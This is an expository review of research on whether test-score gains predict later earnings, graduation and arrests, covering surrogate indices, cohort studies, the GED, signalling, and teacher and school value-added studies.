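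Comparability can also fail when researchers build an index from pupils who took the test with nothing at stake and apply it to pupils whose schools have a lot to lose. Suppose each extra point used to be associated with £30 more in yearly income. If every school now adds ten points through drilling, a pupil who scores 500 will earn £300 less than the index predicts. Comparisons between two groups of these pupils would still be sound, because the same error affects both. But if some schools drill much more than others, regardless of what their pupils know, drilling adds noise to the scores, and each extra point is associated with less than £30.

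Athey and colleagues compare teaching to the test with clickbait. When advertisements are informative, people who click often buy the product, so clicks predict sales. An advertiser who then switches to misleading headlines gets more clicks but no more sales. Measuring both clicks and how long visitors stay on the website would reduce the error in predicting sales, and Athey and colleagues recommend using several tests as surrogates for the same reason. This should help most if teachers are rewarded for only one of the tests, since teachers rewarded for all of them have a reason to drill for all of them.

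### Small classes in Tennessee and New York

Ordinary school records can give the wrong sign even for a programme's effect on test scores. *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2020) compares two sources of data on class size. Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee, randomly assigned children to small or regular classes. Those in small classes scored 0.181 higher in third grade, at about age nine, on a scale that appears to be in standard deviations. In records from New York schools, pupils in small classes scored 0.087 lower in third grade and 0.183 lower in eighth grade.

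Either small classes work differently in New York than in Tennessee, or New York schools put weaker pupils into small classes. The data can't show which is true, and Athey and colleagues assume the second. Adjusting for sex, ethnicity and free school lunches (a sign of low family income) narrows the gap between the two places but doesn't close it. After the adjustment, the small-class effect is +0.157 in Tennessee, compared with −0.048 for third grade and −0.074 for eighth grade in New York.

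Their correction uses the third-grade discrepancy to measure how much weaker the New York pupils in small classes were to begin with. If small classes add 0.157, those pupils started behind by 0.157 + 0.048 = 0.205. Each unit of this deficit goes with 0.64 of a unit in eighth grade, so the deficit explains about 0.13 of the eighth-grade difference. Adding 0.13 to the eighth-grade difference of −0.074 gives a gain of roughly 0.06, or 0.061 in the full calculation. The correction assumes that the same hidden differences between pupils affect both third-grade scores and the later outcome, which is a weaker assumption than surrogacy. Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2025) use a later version of the method in *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* to estimate that making third-grade classes 25 per cent smaller raises high school graduation by 0.7 percentage points.

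The same figures show that third-grade scores fail as a surrogate for eighth-grade scores. Among New York pupils with equal third-grade scores, those from small classes scored 0.039 lower in eighth grade, which is D in the formula above. A surrogate estimate would be 0.157 × 0.64, or about 0.10, but the corrected effect is 0.061, so the third-grade gain overstates the eighth-grade gain by more than half. Such an overstatement can arise without cheating or drilling. The later outcome was only another test score five years on, which should be much easier to predict than income at forty.

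### Checks against long-run trials

The best way to check a surrogate is to take a trial that has already run for years, predict its long-run results from the early ones alone, and compare the prediction with what happened. Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They used data from three other Californian areas to build an index based on employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters. This index predicted a rise of 6.1 points. An index that used only the first quarter predicted 1.1 points, and assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points.

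Conditions favoured this success, since early employment is much closer to later employment than a reading score is to income. Even so, comparability failed a direct test, because people in Riverside had long-run employment about one point lower than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate may have stayed accurate because such a gap affects participants and the control group alike.

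*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reports the same kind of check on nine trials in poorer countries, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after the programme began. The programmes included cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. The true long-run effects averaged 0.105 SD. The surrogate estimates were too low by about 0.05 to 0.07 SD, depending on the statistical method, so they captured roughly half of the true effect. Their standard errors (a measure of statistical uncertainty) were about half as large as those from the real long-run data.

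Bernard and colleagues suggest that surrogate estimates are too low partly because some surrogates are missing. Deworming, for example, might raise income through social skills as well as education, so a researcher who measures only education would miss part of the benefit. The team also finds that the index pulls its predictions too far towards the average, which shrinks the predicted gap between participants and the control group. They suggest treating surrogate estimates as a reasonable lower bound. That advice is risky when test scores carry stakes, because the missing effects may well be harmful, which would make the estimate too high. None of the nine programmes paid teachers or schools by results.

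They also found that the indices that predicted people's outcomes well gave no less biased estimates of the programme's effect. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from almost nothing to 0.92. An index can predict income accurately from things the programme never changes. A strong correlation between test scores and earnings is therefore weak evidence that raising scores will raise earnings.

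Statistical tests often fail to detect a bad surrogate. Chen used an experiment in which a retailer sent marketing emails to some of 64,000 customers, and estimated the effect on purchases from early signs of interest. The surrogate estimate was off by about 25 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7 per cent of the time. A test designed to detect such errors detected them in just 11 per cent of runs. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from companies that use these methods, concludes that no one can validate a surrogate index without some long-run experiments. One experiment can show how well an existing index forecasts, but building an index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has components. Each may take a company a few months, but a school system that wants to measure effects on income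 at forty must wait about three decades.

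## Cohort studies: how well scores predict earnings

In a cohort study, researchers follow people born at about the same time and record their test scores, schooling, jobs and pay. Some of these studies began decades ago, so researchers can now compare participants' childhood scores with their adult earnings. They use these records to estimate B, the extra income associated with each extra point of score. B includes income that comes from family help and other advantages. Researchers try to remove that part by comparing people who have different scores but similar families, health and temperament.

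### Britons born in one week of 1958

The National Child Development Study began with about 17,000 babies born in England, Scotland and Wales in a single week. At 16, those still taking part sat short tests in maths and reading, and interviewers asked them about their take-home pay at 33, 41, 46 and 50. Researchers wrote the maths test for the study, so schools had no reason to drill for it. For full-time workers, the table shows how much more they earned for each extra standard deviation in their combined maths and reading score.

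| What the comparison holds equal | Men at 33 | Men at 50 | Women at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 21% | 22% |
| Family background and health | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| Also behaviour and personality at 11 | 13% | 19% | 19% |
| Also ability and test scores at 11 | 9% | 14% | 14% |
| Also circumstances and personality at 16 | 9% | 14% | 13% |

Family background accounts for less of the link between scores and earnings than one might expect, perhaps because the records describe families only roughly, using details such as the father's occupation and the number of rooms in the house. Controlling for the tests at 11 lowers the figures most. Most pupils who were good at maths at 11 were still good at it at 16, so the last two rows show only how much more people earned if they did better at 16 than their earlier results suggested. These rows probably exclude some of the effect of unrecorded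 help from home, but they also exclude the value of what children had learned by 11. The lower figures are the better guide for a secondary school because its pupils arrive at about that age.

A programme that improves only one subject should raise pay by less than one that improves both. With everything up to age 11 held equal, an extra standard deviation in maths was associated with 9 per cent higher pay for men at 50, and an extra standard deviation in reading with 5 per cent. For women, reading had the stronger association with pay, but the difference between the subjects was not statistically clear for either sex.

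Teachers also rated the pupils' personalities at 16. Among men with equal scores, those rated one SD more hardworking earned about 3 per cent more between the ages of 33 and 50, and those rated one SD more sociable earned about 4 per cent more. None of the ratings clearly predicted women's pay. A teacher's mark from 1 to 5 is a crude measure of character, so these figures may well be too low.

The comparison also leaves out anyone without a full-time job, and higher scores may help people find work. Including part-timers, and counting unemployed men as having no pay, raises the men's average figure for maths from 7 to about 11 per cent, and for reading from 5 to about 7. Stijepic (2020), in *Employment effects of skills around the world*, finds that among adults in 32 countries, one extra SD of numeracy is associated with an 8.4-percentage-point higher chance of having a job.

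### Whole states and other countries

Comparing states over time avoids some problems with comparing individuals. In *What Do Changes in State Test Scores Imply for Later Life Outcomes?*, Doty, Kane and colleagues (2022) used scores from the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Between 1990 and 2019, average eighth-grade maths scores on this test rose by 0.94 SD in North Carolina but by only 0.10 SD in Iowa. The researchers matched each state's average to the later incomes of people born there 13 years before the test. The method compares each state with its own past, so the result is not biased if a state is simply richer than its neighbours.

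Cohorts from states with larger score gains later earned about 8 per cent more for each standard deviation of improvement. Doty and colleagues' estimate ranged from roughly 6 to 12 per cent, depending on which controls they included for parents' education, region and local job markets. When they allowed each state its own steady trend, the estimate hardly changed but its standard error nearly doubled. Most of the evidence therefore comes from slow changes over many years, and other steady improvements in the same states could explain part of the link. The published version, *What do changes in state NAEP scores imply for birth cohorts' later life outcomes?* (2025), reports a narrower range of 6 to 8 per cent, about two thirds of the link between scores and earnings that earlier research found when comparing individuals. Controlling for children's health made little difference.

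Results for other outcomes were mixed. Cohorts with higher scores were more likely to finish high school and enrol in college, and less likely to become teenage mothers or go to prison. But Doty and colleagues found no clear link between scores and bachelor's degrees, home ownership or occupational prestige, and higher-scoring cohorts were, surprisingly, more likely to receive food stamps. The oldest people in the data were only about 42, so their best-paid years may still have been ahead.

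A third approach is to test adults and compare their scores with their current earnings. *Returns to Skills around the World* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2013) did this with an international survey of adult skills. Among mid-career workers, one extra SD of numeracy went with 18 per cent higher wages on average, 12 to 15 per cent in the Nordic countries and 28 per cent in the United States. The paper also calculates that studies of young workers underestimate the lifetime figure by about a quarter. However, the survey tested people who had been working for years, and some jobs, such as accounting, may have improved their numeracy.

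A single value for B may mislead because the link between scores and earnings differs between countries. Hanushek and colleagues found smaller wage differences between people with higher and lower skills where unions are stronger, employment protection is stricter and the public sector is larger. A Norwegian and an American who are equally good at maths may be equally useful to their employers, yet the American's pay will reflect that skill more. The link also seems to depend on the pace of change. *Coping with Change*, by Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, reports higher returns to skills in countries that have recently grown faster.

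How well scores predict earnings may also depend on the test. *Trends in International Assessments and Outcomes in Adulthood* compares PISA, an international test of how well 15-year-olds can apply what they know, with TIMSS, which is closer to the school curriculum. Improvements on PISA were associated with higher adult incomes, but there was little sign of the same pattern for TIMSS.

### One person and a group average

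Test scores can predict a difference of 15 or 20 per cent in average pay and still predict individuals' pay very poorly. Heckman and Kautz (2012), in *Hard Evidence on Soft Skills*, examined Americans who were 14 to 21 in 1979 and had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test, an achievement test for military recruits. The scores accounted for 17 per cent of the variance in men's earnings at 35, and 9 per cent of the variance in women's. Heckman and Kautz estimate that errors in the earnings records account for at most 15 to 30 per cent of the variance, so more than half of the variance among men has other causes.

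A share of 17 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.41, since 0.41 squared is 0.17. For simplicity, the following comparisons assume that earnings follow a bell curve. If one man scored an SD higher than another, he will earn more about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If one class of 25 scored an SD higher on average than another, it will have the higher average income about 95 per cent of the time, because individual luck and talents largely cancel out. With 1,000 people in each group, the higher-scoring group is almost certain to have the higher average income.

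Test scores can be useful to a ministry even if they are a poor basis for telling a 16-year-old what to expect from life, because averaging cancels random differences between pupils. It cancels only random differences, so if the pupils in one class have richer parents or live near better jobs, a larger class will not remove that advantage.

Scores also predict earnings partly because they reflect more than academic skill. Borghans, Golsteyn and colleagues (2016), in *What Grades and Achievement Tests Measure*, find that both IQ and personality predict achievement test scores, and that these scores predict adult outcomes better than IQ does. Among Britons born in 1970, IQ alone explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in wages. Scores also depend on effort during the test. Heckman and Kautz describe an experiment in which cash rewards raised performance on a simple coding-speed test,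 especially among less conscientious men. If a persistent pupil scores high and later earns well, some of the pay may come from persistence, which a course that teaches only algebra would not develop.

### The GED

Americans who leave high school without a diploma can take the GED (General Educational Development) test. Passing it certifies that their skills match those of high-school graduates who do not go on to college. The GED accounts for 12 per cent of the high-school credentials issued in the United States each year, according to Heckman, Humphries and Kautz in *The Myth of Achievement Tests*.

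GED holders score as well on achievement tests as high school graduates who do not enrol in college. But Heckman and colleagues found that the graduates do far better in earnings, employment, further education and health. Heckman and Kautz report that, after adjusting for differences in ability, GED holders fare much more like other dropouts than like graduates. They conclude that the test does not measure traits such as perseverance, which people need both to finish school and to keep a job.

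In surrogate terms, D is not zero here, because two groups with the same scores reached them by different routes and had different incomes. The reason for the income gap is less certain, because people choose whether to leave school, and many leave for reasons that have little to do with character. About half of the young women who drop out do so because of pregnancy or marriage, and those who later take the GED tend to take it when their youngest child is two or three. Men often take it after losing a job. Someone with a small child or a gap in their work record may earn less than a graduate who is no more persevering.

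Graduates also spent more time in school, where they may have learned useful things that neither test covers, and employers may think less of a GED than of a diploma. The case shows that a score can leave out much of what matters for income, but it is weaker evidence about which missing skills matter or whether schools could teach them. It also does not show that the tested skills are useless. In the British cohort, scores predicted pay even among people with similar ratings for behaviour and personality.

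### Signalling and a place in the queue

Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they look at qualifications. Economists call a qualification a signal to the extent that it raises someone's pay by changing what employers believe about them, rather than by making them better at the work.

Suppose ten applicants compete for four jobs that pay £40,000 and six that pay £25,000, and employers choose by exam results. A tutor lifts the fifth applicant to fourth place without making that person any better at either job. The applicant gains £15,000 a year, the one who drops to fifth loses £15,000, and total pay remains £310,000. If all ten hire equally good tutors, the order stays the same and they have all spent money on tutoring without earning more. Ranking applicants has some value if the better-paid jobs need the skills the exam reveals, but coaching everyone does not improve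 the ranking.

Researchers can use the GED to separate the effect of a certificate from the effect of the skills behind it, because people who narrowly pass know almost as much as people who narrowly fail. In *Labor-Market Returns to the GED Using Regression Discontinuity Analysis*, Jepsen, Mueser and Troske compared these two groups and accounted for the many people who retake the test. The certificate had no clear effect on women's employment or earnings. It raised men's earnings in the second year after the test but not in later years. Other economists compared dropouts with equal scores in states with different pass marks. They found that the certificate alone raised yearly earnings by 10 to 19 per cent among young white dropouts near the pass mark. The certificate itself may therefore raise some people's earnings for a time.

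*Who Benefits from the GED?* (2018) reports that in Massachusetts the GED certificate substantially increased college enrolment and persistence among dropouts who had taken adult education classes.

Employers never saw the British cohort's test scores, so the scores themselves could not serve as signals, but they could reflect skills that helped people pass exams that employers did see. The raw figure for men rose from 16 per cent at age 33 to 21 per cent at 50, although formal tests found little clear change with age. If pay depended only on first impressions, the link between scores and pay should have faded as employers got to know their workers. Its persistence suggests that the skills, or traits that go with them, remain valuable at work, but a good first job can also lead to better ones throughout a career.

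If learning only moved people up a queue within their own state, a state whose pupils all improved would be no richer for it. The 8 per cent that Doty and colleagues found using state averages counts against that extreme view. It is not conclusive, because people born in North Carolina also compete with people from Alabama and may have taken some of their places. The state-level link is two thirds the size of the individual one, but signalling does not necessarily account for the other third. Family advantages could inflate the individual figure, and the state figure is also imprecise because about a fifth of 13-year-olds no longer live in the state where they were born.

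The distinction matters when governments count the sum of private gains as a benefit to society. Doty and colleagues estimate that, if permanent, the 0.2 SD fall in American maths scores between 2019 and 2022 would cost 48 million pupils $900 billion in lifetime earnings. To the extent that the 8 per cent reflects people overtaking others, that figure is too high, because pupils keep their relative positions when everyone's scores fall together. But earnings also leave out benefits to other people. In the same data, one extra SD in maths was associated with 36 per cent fewer arrests for violent crime.

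Suppose a ministry is considering a programme that would raise 100,000 pupils' scores by 0.1 SD, and that each extra SD causes a pupil's income to rise by £3,000 a year. Together the pupils would gain £30 million a year. If 40 per cent of that gain comes at other people's expense, society gains only £18 million. A programme that costs the equivalent of £24 million a year would then be worth funding only if it also saved the public more than £6 million a year, for example by reducing crime.

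## Teacher and school comparisons: do those who raise scores also raise later outcomes?

If better teaching of tested subjects leads to higher pay, pupils whose teachers are unusually good at raising scores should earn more as adults. Comparing teachers avoids a weakness of the cohort studies, in which a high-scoring pupil might also have well-off parents or be very persistent. When two similar classes get different teachers, later differences between the classes probably come from the teaching. But researchers must check that the classes were similar, because schools rarely assign pupils at random. Some parents ask for a particular teacher, and a head may send the most restless pupils to whoever copes with them best.

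### Estimating value-added

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, estimated value-added for teachers in New York City. They used 18 million maths and English tests that children in grades three to eight took between 1989 and 2009. The method has three steps:

1. Predict each pupil's score from earlier scores, background and the make-up of the class and school, then subtract the prediction from the actual score.
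2. Average these differences over the class.
3. Forecast the teacher's effect in a given year from the class averages in other years, giving more weight to the years closest to it.

Suppose a class is predicted to score 0.10 SD above the district average and scores 0.25 SD above it. Some of the 0.15 SD difference may be luck, since something like a dog barking outside can affect a whole class's scores. If the researchers have data on only one earlier class, they multiply its difference by the correlation between a teacher's class averages in successive years. With a correlation of 0.4, the forecast difference for the teacher's next class is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 SD. This is smaller than the first difference for the same reason that pupils who come top in one test tend to do a little less well in the next.

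Chetty and colleagues rate each teacher without using data from the year they want to forecast, because a lucky class would otherwise raise both the rating and the result they compare it with. In the first step, they estimate how much background matters by comparing only pupils of the same teacher. If better-off pupils tend to get better teachers, a comparison across teachers would credit some of the good teaching to the pupils' families.

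By this measure, a year with a teacher one SD above average raises a pupil's scores by about 0.14 SD in maths and 0.10 SD in English.

These figures would be too high if the best-rated teachers got pupils who were going to improve anyway. Chetty and colleagues call this error forecast bias, and define it by imagining a school that assigns pupils at random. The bias is zero if pupils who get a teacher rated 0.10 higher then score 0.10 higher, and 15 per cent if they score only 0.085 higher. In symbols, B = 1 − λ, where λ is the real gain in scores for each point of rating.

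The first check for bias used parents' tax records, which the ratings had left out. Omitting parents' income and similar details biased the forecasts by at most 0.3 per cent. Children of richer parents had slightly better teachers, but the children's earlier scores already accounted for the difference.

The second check used staff changes. If a highly rated fourth-grade teacher leaves a school in 1995, that year's fourth-graders should score lower than the previous year's, by the amount the ratings imply. Across the city, scores moved almost exactly as predicted, with an estimated bias of 2.6 per cent and a 95 per cent confidence interval that reached up to 9.1 per cent. Ratings that ignored pupils' earlier scores had a bias of over 40 per cent.

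### Adult earnings in New York

In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) then matched about a million of these children to their tax records as adults. Pupils who had a teacher one SD better in a single grade earned 1.3 per cent more at age 28. They were 0.82 percentage points more likely to be at college at 20, against an average of 37 per cent. They were also less likely to have a child as a teenager, and more likely to save for retirement and to live in a neighbourhood with many graduates. If the 1.3 per cent gain lasts for a whole career, each pupil earns about $39,000 more in total, which is worth $7,000 at age 12 with an interest rate of 5 per cent.

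A teacher of this kind raises scores by about 0.12 SD, averaged across the two subjects, so the earnings gain is roughly 11 per cent for each SD of score. The comparable figure in the British cohort study was 9 to 14 per cent, for men with similar families and similar results at age 11. Chetty and colleagues also find that the gain is close to what the ordinary correlation between scores and earnings in their data would predict.

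This agreement is surprising because most of a teacher's effect on scores disappears over the next few grades, which researchers call fade-out. If pupils' scores soon return to roughly where they would have been, something else must explain the benefit at age 28. The best teachers may also teach habits or interests that tests barely measure. In that case, the rise in scores is a sign of good teaching, and we should not expect drilling pupils on old papers to raise their later pay as much, even if it raises their scores equally.

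The earnings figure is also less secure than the college figure. Chetty and colleagues used staff changes to make a second estimate of the effect on college attendance, and got 0.86 points, almost the same as before. For earnings, this method gave too imprecise a result to be useful. The 1.3 per cent therefore depends on the assumption that, among pupils with similar records, the classes of good and bad teachers do not differ in anything else that affects earnings. Chetty and colleagues call this a very strong assumption.

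They use the results to evaluate a proposal by the economist Eric Hanushek to replace the lowest-rated 5 per cent of teachers with average ones. Each replacement would raise a class's total lifetime income by about $1.4 million, or about $250,000 when future earnings are discounted to their value when the pupils are 12. However, a district can only estimate a teacher's true value-added. If it used three years of test results to choose whom to replace, it would dismiss some teachers who had only been unlucky, and the discounted gain would fall to $185,000. That is still about ten times the amount that, by another estimate, a district would have to add to salaries to compensate teachers for the risk of dismissal.

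Chetty and colleagues say this proposal depends on value-added remaining a good guide to long-term effects once districts use it to judge teachers. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that it would. The researchers' records end in 2009, when districts were only beginning to use the measure for this purpose, so the $250,000 estimate is based on teachers who mostly had little reason to try to raise their ratings.

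### Rothstein's objection

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the whole analysis with records from North Carolina and got very similar results. He also checked whether changes in teachers' ratings were related to pupils' scores from the year before, which teachers new to the grade could not have affected. When the average rating of a grade's teachers rose by 0.10, the pupils' earlier scores were higher by about 0.014, so better-rated teachers seemed to arrive together with better-prepared pupils. After allowing for this, and for classes that the original analysis had left out, Rothstein estimated the forecast bias at about 15 per cent.

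He found more serious problems with the long-run results. When he controlled for differences between the pupils of high- and low-rated teachers, the effects on later outcomes in North Carolina shrank by 33 to 80 per cent, depending on the outcome. The estimates from staff changes were no longer clearly different from zero. He concluded that value-added may provide little or no information about teachers' long-run effects. His data did not include earnings, but a reduction of that size would cut the 1.3 per cent earnings effect in New York to between 0.3 and 0.9 per cent.

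Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reply that the check on earlier scores can fail even when teachers' ratings are unbiased. If a teacher moves up with a class from fourth grade to fifth, a lucky year in fourth grade raises both the teacher's rating and the pupils' earlier scores. Excluding teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before reduced the link between ratings and earlier scores in New York from 0.171 to 0.052, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but hardly changed the estimate of forecast bias. Chetty and his colleagues also argue that Rothstein's controls compare pupils across teachers, and so attribute some of the effect of good teaching to the pupils.

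Rothstein finds the same link in North Carolina when he predicts pupils' scores only from characteristics such as race and free school lunches. Luck on a test cannot change those characteristics, so this kind of luck cannot fully explain the link there. Chetty and colleagues found no such link in New York, so the difference between the two places may be real.

Researchers disagree fairly little about teachers' effects on scores. As Chetty and colleagues point out, every estimate implies that at least 86 per cent of the difference between teachers' ratings reflects a real effect on their pupils' scores. Long-run effects are harder to settle because pupils have no earlier earnings to control for. A pupil's previous maths score captures most of what the family has contributed to the pupil's maths, but it may miss a family contact who later helps the pupil find a job. The North Carolina results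 are also too imprecise to rule out either no effect or the effects found in New York.

The ratings may also be unfair to individual teachers even if they are right on average, because errors in favour of some teachers can cancel errors against others. Rothstein estimates that about 25 per cent of classifications would be wrong in a best case, and warns that teachers would have a reason to seek pupils who inflate their ratings.

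### Teachers who improve behaviour

If good teachers help their pupils partly through habits that tests don't measure, a measure of those habits should reveal good teachers who don't stand out on test scores. In a 2018 study, the economist C. Kirabo Jackson looked for such teachers using data on about 574,000 ninth-graders in North Carolina. He combined absences, suspensions, course grades and on-time promotion to tenth grade into one index of behaviour, then estimated each teacher's value-added for both this index and test scores. He describes the study in *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, published in Education Next.

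Pupils whose teacher was at the 85th percentile for improving behaviour were 1.46 percentage points more likely to finish high school on time than pupils with an average teacher. For a teacher at the 85th percentile for raising test scores, the gain was 0.12 percentage points. Teachers who were good at one were only a little more likely to be good at the other than would be expected by chance. Among the third of teachers who did worst at improving behaviour, nearly 40 per cent were above average at raising scores.

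In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, an earlier draft of the study, Jackson (2016) explains the result with a model much like the one for choosing between a programme that raises scores and one that builds non-cognitive skills. A teacher who improves only non-cognitive skills can look average when judged by test scores and still do more for pupils' later outcomes than one who raises scores. Jackson suggests this could explain Gary Chamberlain's finding that test-score value-added may capture less than a fifth of teachers' total effect.

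The comparison somewhat favours behaviour, because the behaviour measure includes moving up from ninth grade on time, which is an early step towards graduating on time. A maths test has no such built-in link to graduation. Graduation is also only a distant proxy for welfare. Jackson's data stop at the end of high school, so they don't include these pupils' later earnings or satisfaction with their lives.

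### Do generous grades explain the result?

Course grades are another possible source of error because the teacher awards them. A lenient ninth-grade teacher who passes everyone raises the behaviour index and helps pupils collect the credits they need to graduate, without teaching them anything. Such a teacher would appear to have a large effect on both behaviour and graduation.

Backes, Cowan and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure a Teacher*, repeated the comparison in Massachusetts with pupils in grades seven, eight and ten. They first calculated nontest value-added from the same four measures, then changed how they constructed it. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of having a teacher who is one standard deviation better.

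| Ingredients of nontest value-added | High school graduation | College enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Without course grades | 0.58 | 1.39 |
| Course grades only | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Lenient marking does not appear to explain the result, because the effects did not shrink when the researchers removed grades, and grades alone did not predict graduation well. Repeating a school year cannot explain much of the Massachusetts result either, because fewer than 1 per cent of these pupils repeated one.

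Backes and colleagues also compared their findings with those of earlier studies. In the studies that measured teachers' value-added for both test scores and behaviour, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. Even at 0.21, a teacher's effect on scores accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in effects on behaviour. The next table gives the gain in graduation rates, in percentage points, from having a teacher one SD better on each measure.

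| Place and grades | Correlation of test and nontest value-added | Gain from test value-added | Gain from nontest value-added |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 9 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Californian district, 7 to 11 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Unnamed large district, 3 to 5 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| North Carolina, 4 to 8 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Massachusetts, 7, 8 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

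Nontest value-added has the larger effect in every row. Generous marking could not explain this in the Californian study, which used only unexcused absences, or in the North Carolina study of younger pupils, which left out grades. The gap is widest in Jackson's study of ninth-graders. It almost vanished in Los Angeles, where researchers counted dropouts instead of graduates. Teachers rated better on the test measure reduced dropping out by 0.2 points, and those rated better on the nontest measure reduced it by 0.3.

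Whether test or nontest value-added matters more also depends on the outcome. In Massachusetts, a teacher one standard deviation better at raising scores made pupils 0.4 percentage points more likely to attend a selective college, while nontest value-added made almost no difference. Nontest value-added mattered more for whether pupils went to college at all. Pupils at risk of dropping out may need a reason to come to school, while strong pupils choosing between colleges may gain more from a few more points in maths.

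Effects on behaviour are harder to attribute to a particular teacher than effects on scores. A pupil's maths result mainly reflects the maths teacher's work, but the same attendance record is used for all of the pupil's teachers. When Backes and colleagues used staff changes to estimate teachers' effects, as Chetty's team had done, the estimated effect of nontest value-added on graduation fell from 0.54 points to 0.06. The standard error was 0.42, so the result is compatible with both no effect and the original estimate. In the same analysis, test value-added raised college enrolment by 0.77 points, close to the New York figure and far above the 0.15 in the main analysis, but this estimate is also imprecise.

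### Arrests

A teacher might also seem to improve behaviour by reporting less misbehaviour. Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov (2021), in *The Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact*, guarded against this by counting suspensions and absences in the following school year, when the pupils usually had a different teacher. They linked the school records of more than 1.7 million pupils in North Carolina to court records to study arrests between the ages of 16 and 21.

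Teachers who raised scores had no clear effect on arrests. Those who were one standard deviation better at improving behaviour reduced arrests, convictions and imprisonment by 2 to 4 per cent, with the largest reductions for the most serious events. In a table compiled by Backes and colleagues, the chance of arrest falls by 0.36 percentage points for teachers who improved behaviour and by 0.08 points for those who raised scores. Teachers who raised scores did increase college attendance, by about as much as in New York.

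Rose and colleagues found the same pattern among twins. Across all pupils, those with higher scores are much less likely to be arrested, but the difference is far smaller between twins, who share a home. Much of the link between scores and arrests therefore seems to come from families. When twins were compared, better behaviour still reduced arrests by about as much as teachers who improve behaviour do.

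A teacher one standard deviation better at preventing arrests lowers the arrest rate by 2.8 percentage points, but teachers' effects on scores, behaviour and study habits together explain at most 4 per cent of the variation in their effects on arrests. Only about a fifth of the variation in teachers' effects on behaviour and long-run outcomes is within schools, so some of what looks like a teacher's effect may come from the school's discipline policy or neighbourhood. However, the pattern held when Rose and colleagues compared only teachers in the same school.

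### Score gains that last a year

Another way to get more information from test scores is to wait a year and see how much of the gain fades out. In *Making Teaching Last*, Gilraine and Pope (2020) split teachers' value-added into a part that still shows in the next year's test and a part that does not. Suppose a teacher's class finishes the year 0.20 SD ahead of similar classes, and the same pupils are 0.08 SD ahead a year later. The teacher's lasting value-added is 0.08 SD and the short-lived part is 0.12 SD. The method assumes that the pupils' next teachers are no better or worse than anyone else's.

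The study covered about 550,000 pupils in grades three to five of a large urban district. The short-lived part accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in value-added, and the lasting part for 40 per cent. Teachers who were better on one part tended to be slightly worse on the other. A teacher one standard deviation better on the lasting part raised high school graduation by 0.7 percentage points and scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, by 9 points out of 1,600. Pupils also missed fewer days of high school. A teacher who was better only on the short-lived part made no difference to these outcomes or made them slightly worse.

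Gilraine and Pope suggest that short-lived gains come from teachers who get pupils to memorise material for the test. Such gains could also be real knowledge that the next year's test does not cover, such as a topic in geometry, but that knowledge should have been of some use in high school. Only the lasting part of the gains was correlated with value-added for behaviour, so a test taken a year later may partly reflect whether a teacher left pupils willing to work.

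In practice the improvement is limited, because the lasting part of a teacher's effect is harder to measure. In a simulation with three years of data, replacing a teacher rated among the lowest on the usual measure led to one more pupil graduating over the next ten years, compared with 1.2 more when teachers were rated on the lasting part. The choice of measure matters much more to the teachers, since over 70 per cent of those a district would dismiss under the usual measure would keep their jobs under the other.

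Scott Carrell and James West found that, at the US Air Force Academy, professors whose students did best in compulsory first-year courses such as calculus tended to have students who did worse in the more advanced courses that followed. All sections of a first-year course take the same exams, and the academy assigns students to professors at random, which rules out the possibility that these professors attracted weaker students. However, the later outcome is only a course result, and professors at a military academy may not resemble primary school teachers.

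Lavy and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Alternative Measures of Teachers' Value Added and Impact on Short and Long-Term*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ordinary scores. They studied 449 teachers in 21 Greek high schools, where the rules also require random assignment to classes. A teacher one SD better at raising scores made pupils 7 percentage points more likely to go on to university. They also calculated teachers' value-added directly from university outcomes and found that it had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 with test-score value-added. The two measures predicted pupils' later success about equally well.

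The Greek and American results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Greek universities admit students by their marks in national exams, so a teacher who raises those marks almost automatically improves pupils' chances of admission, even if the pupils soon forget what they memorised. If the number of places is fixed, one pupil's success may also mean another's rejection. The Greek study shows that scores can matter a great deal when institutions use them to allocate opportunities, but it does not follow pupils into work, where employers might notice what they have forgotten.

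### High schools in Massachusetts and Chicago

Researchers can estimate a whole school's value-added in the same way as a teacher's. Mbekeani, Papay and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding High Schools' Effects on Longer-Term Outcomes*, followed about 285,000 pupils who entered 258 Massachusetts high schools between 2002 and 2006. They controlled for pupils' eighth-grade scores, attendance and backgrounds, and for whether they already planned to go to college.

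At about age 30, pupils who had attended a school at the 80th percentile for its effect on earnings earned 25 per cent more, or roughly $10,500 more a year, than similar pupils from a school at the 20th percentile. In a similar comparison for degrees, pupils at the higher-ranked school were 31 per cent more likely to finish a four-year college course.

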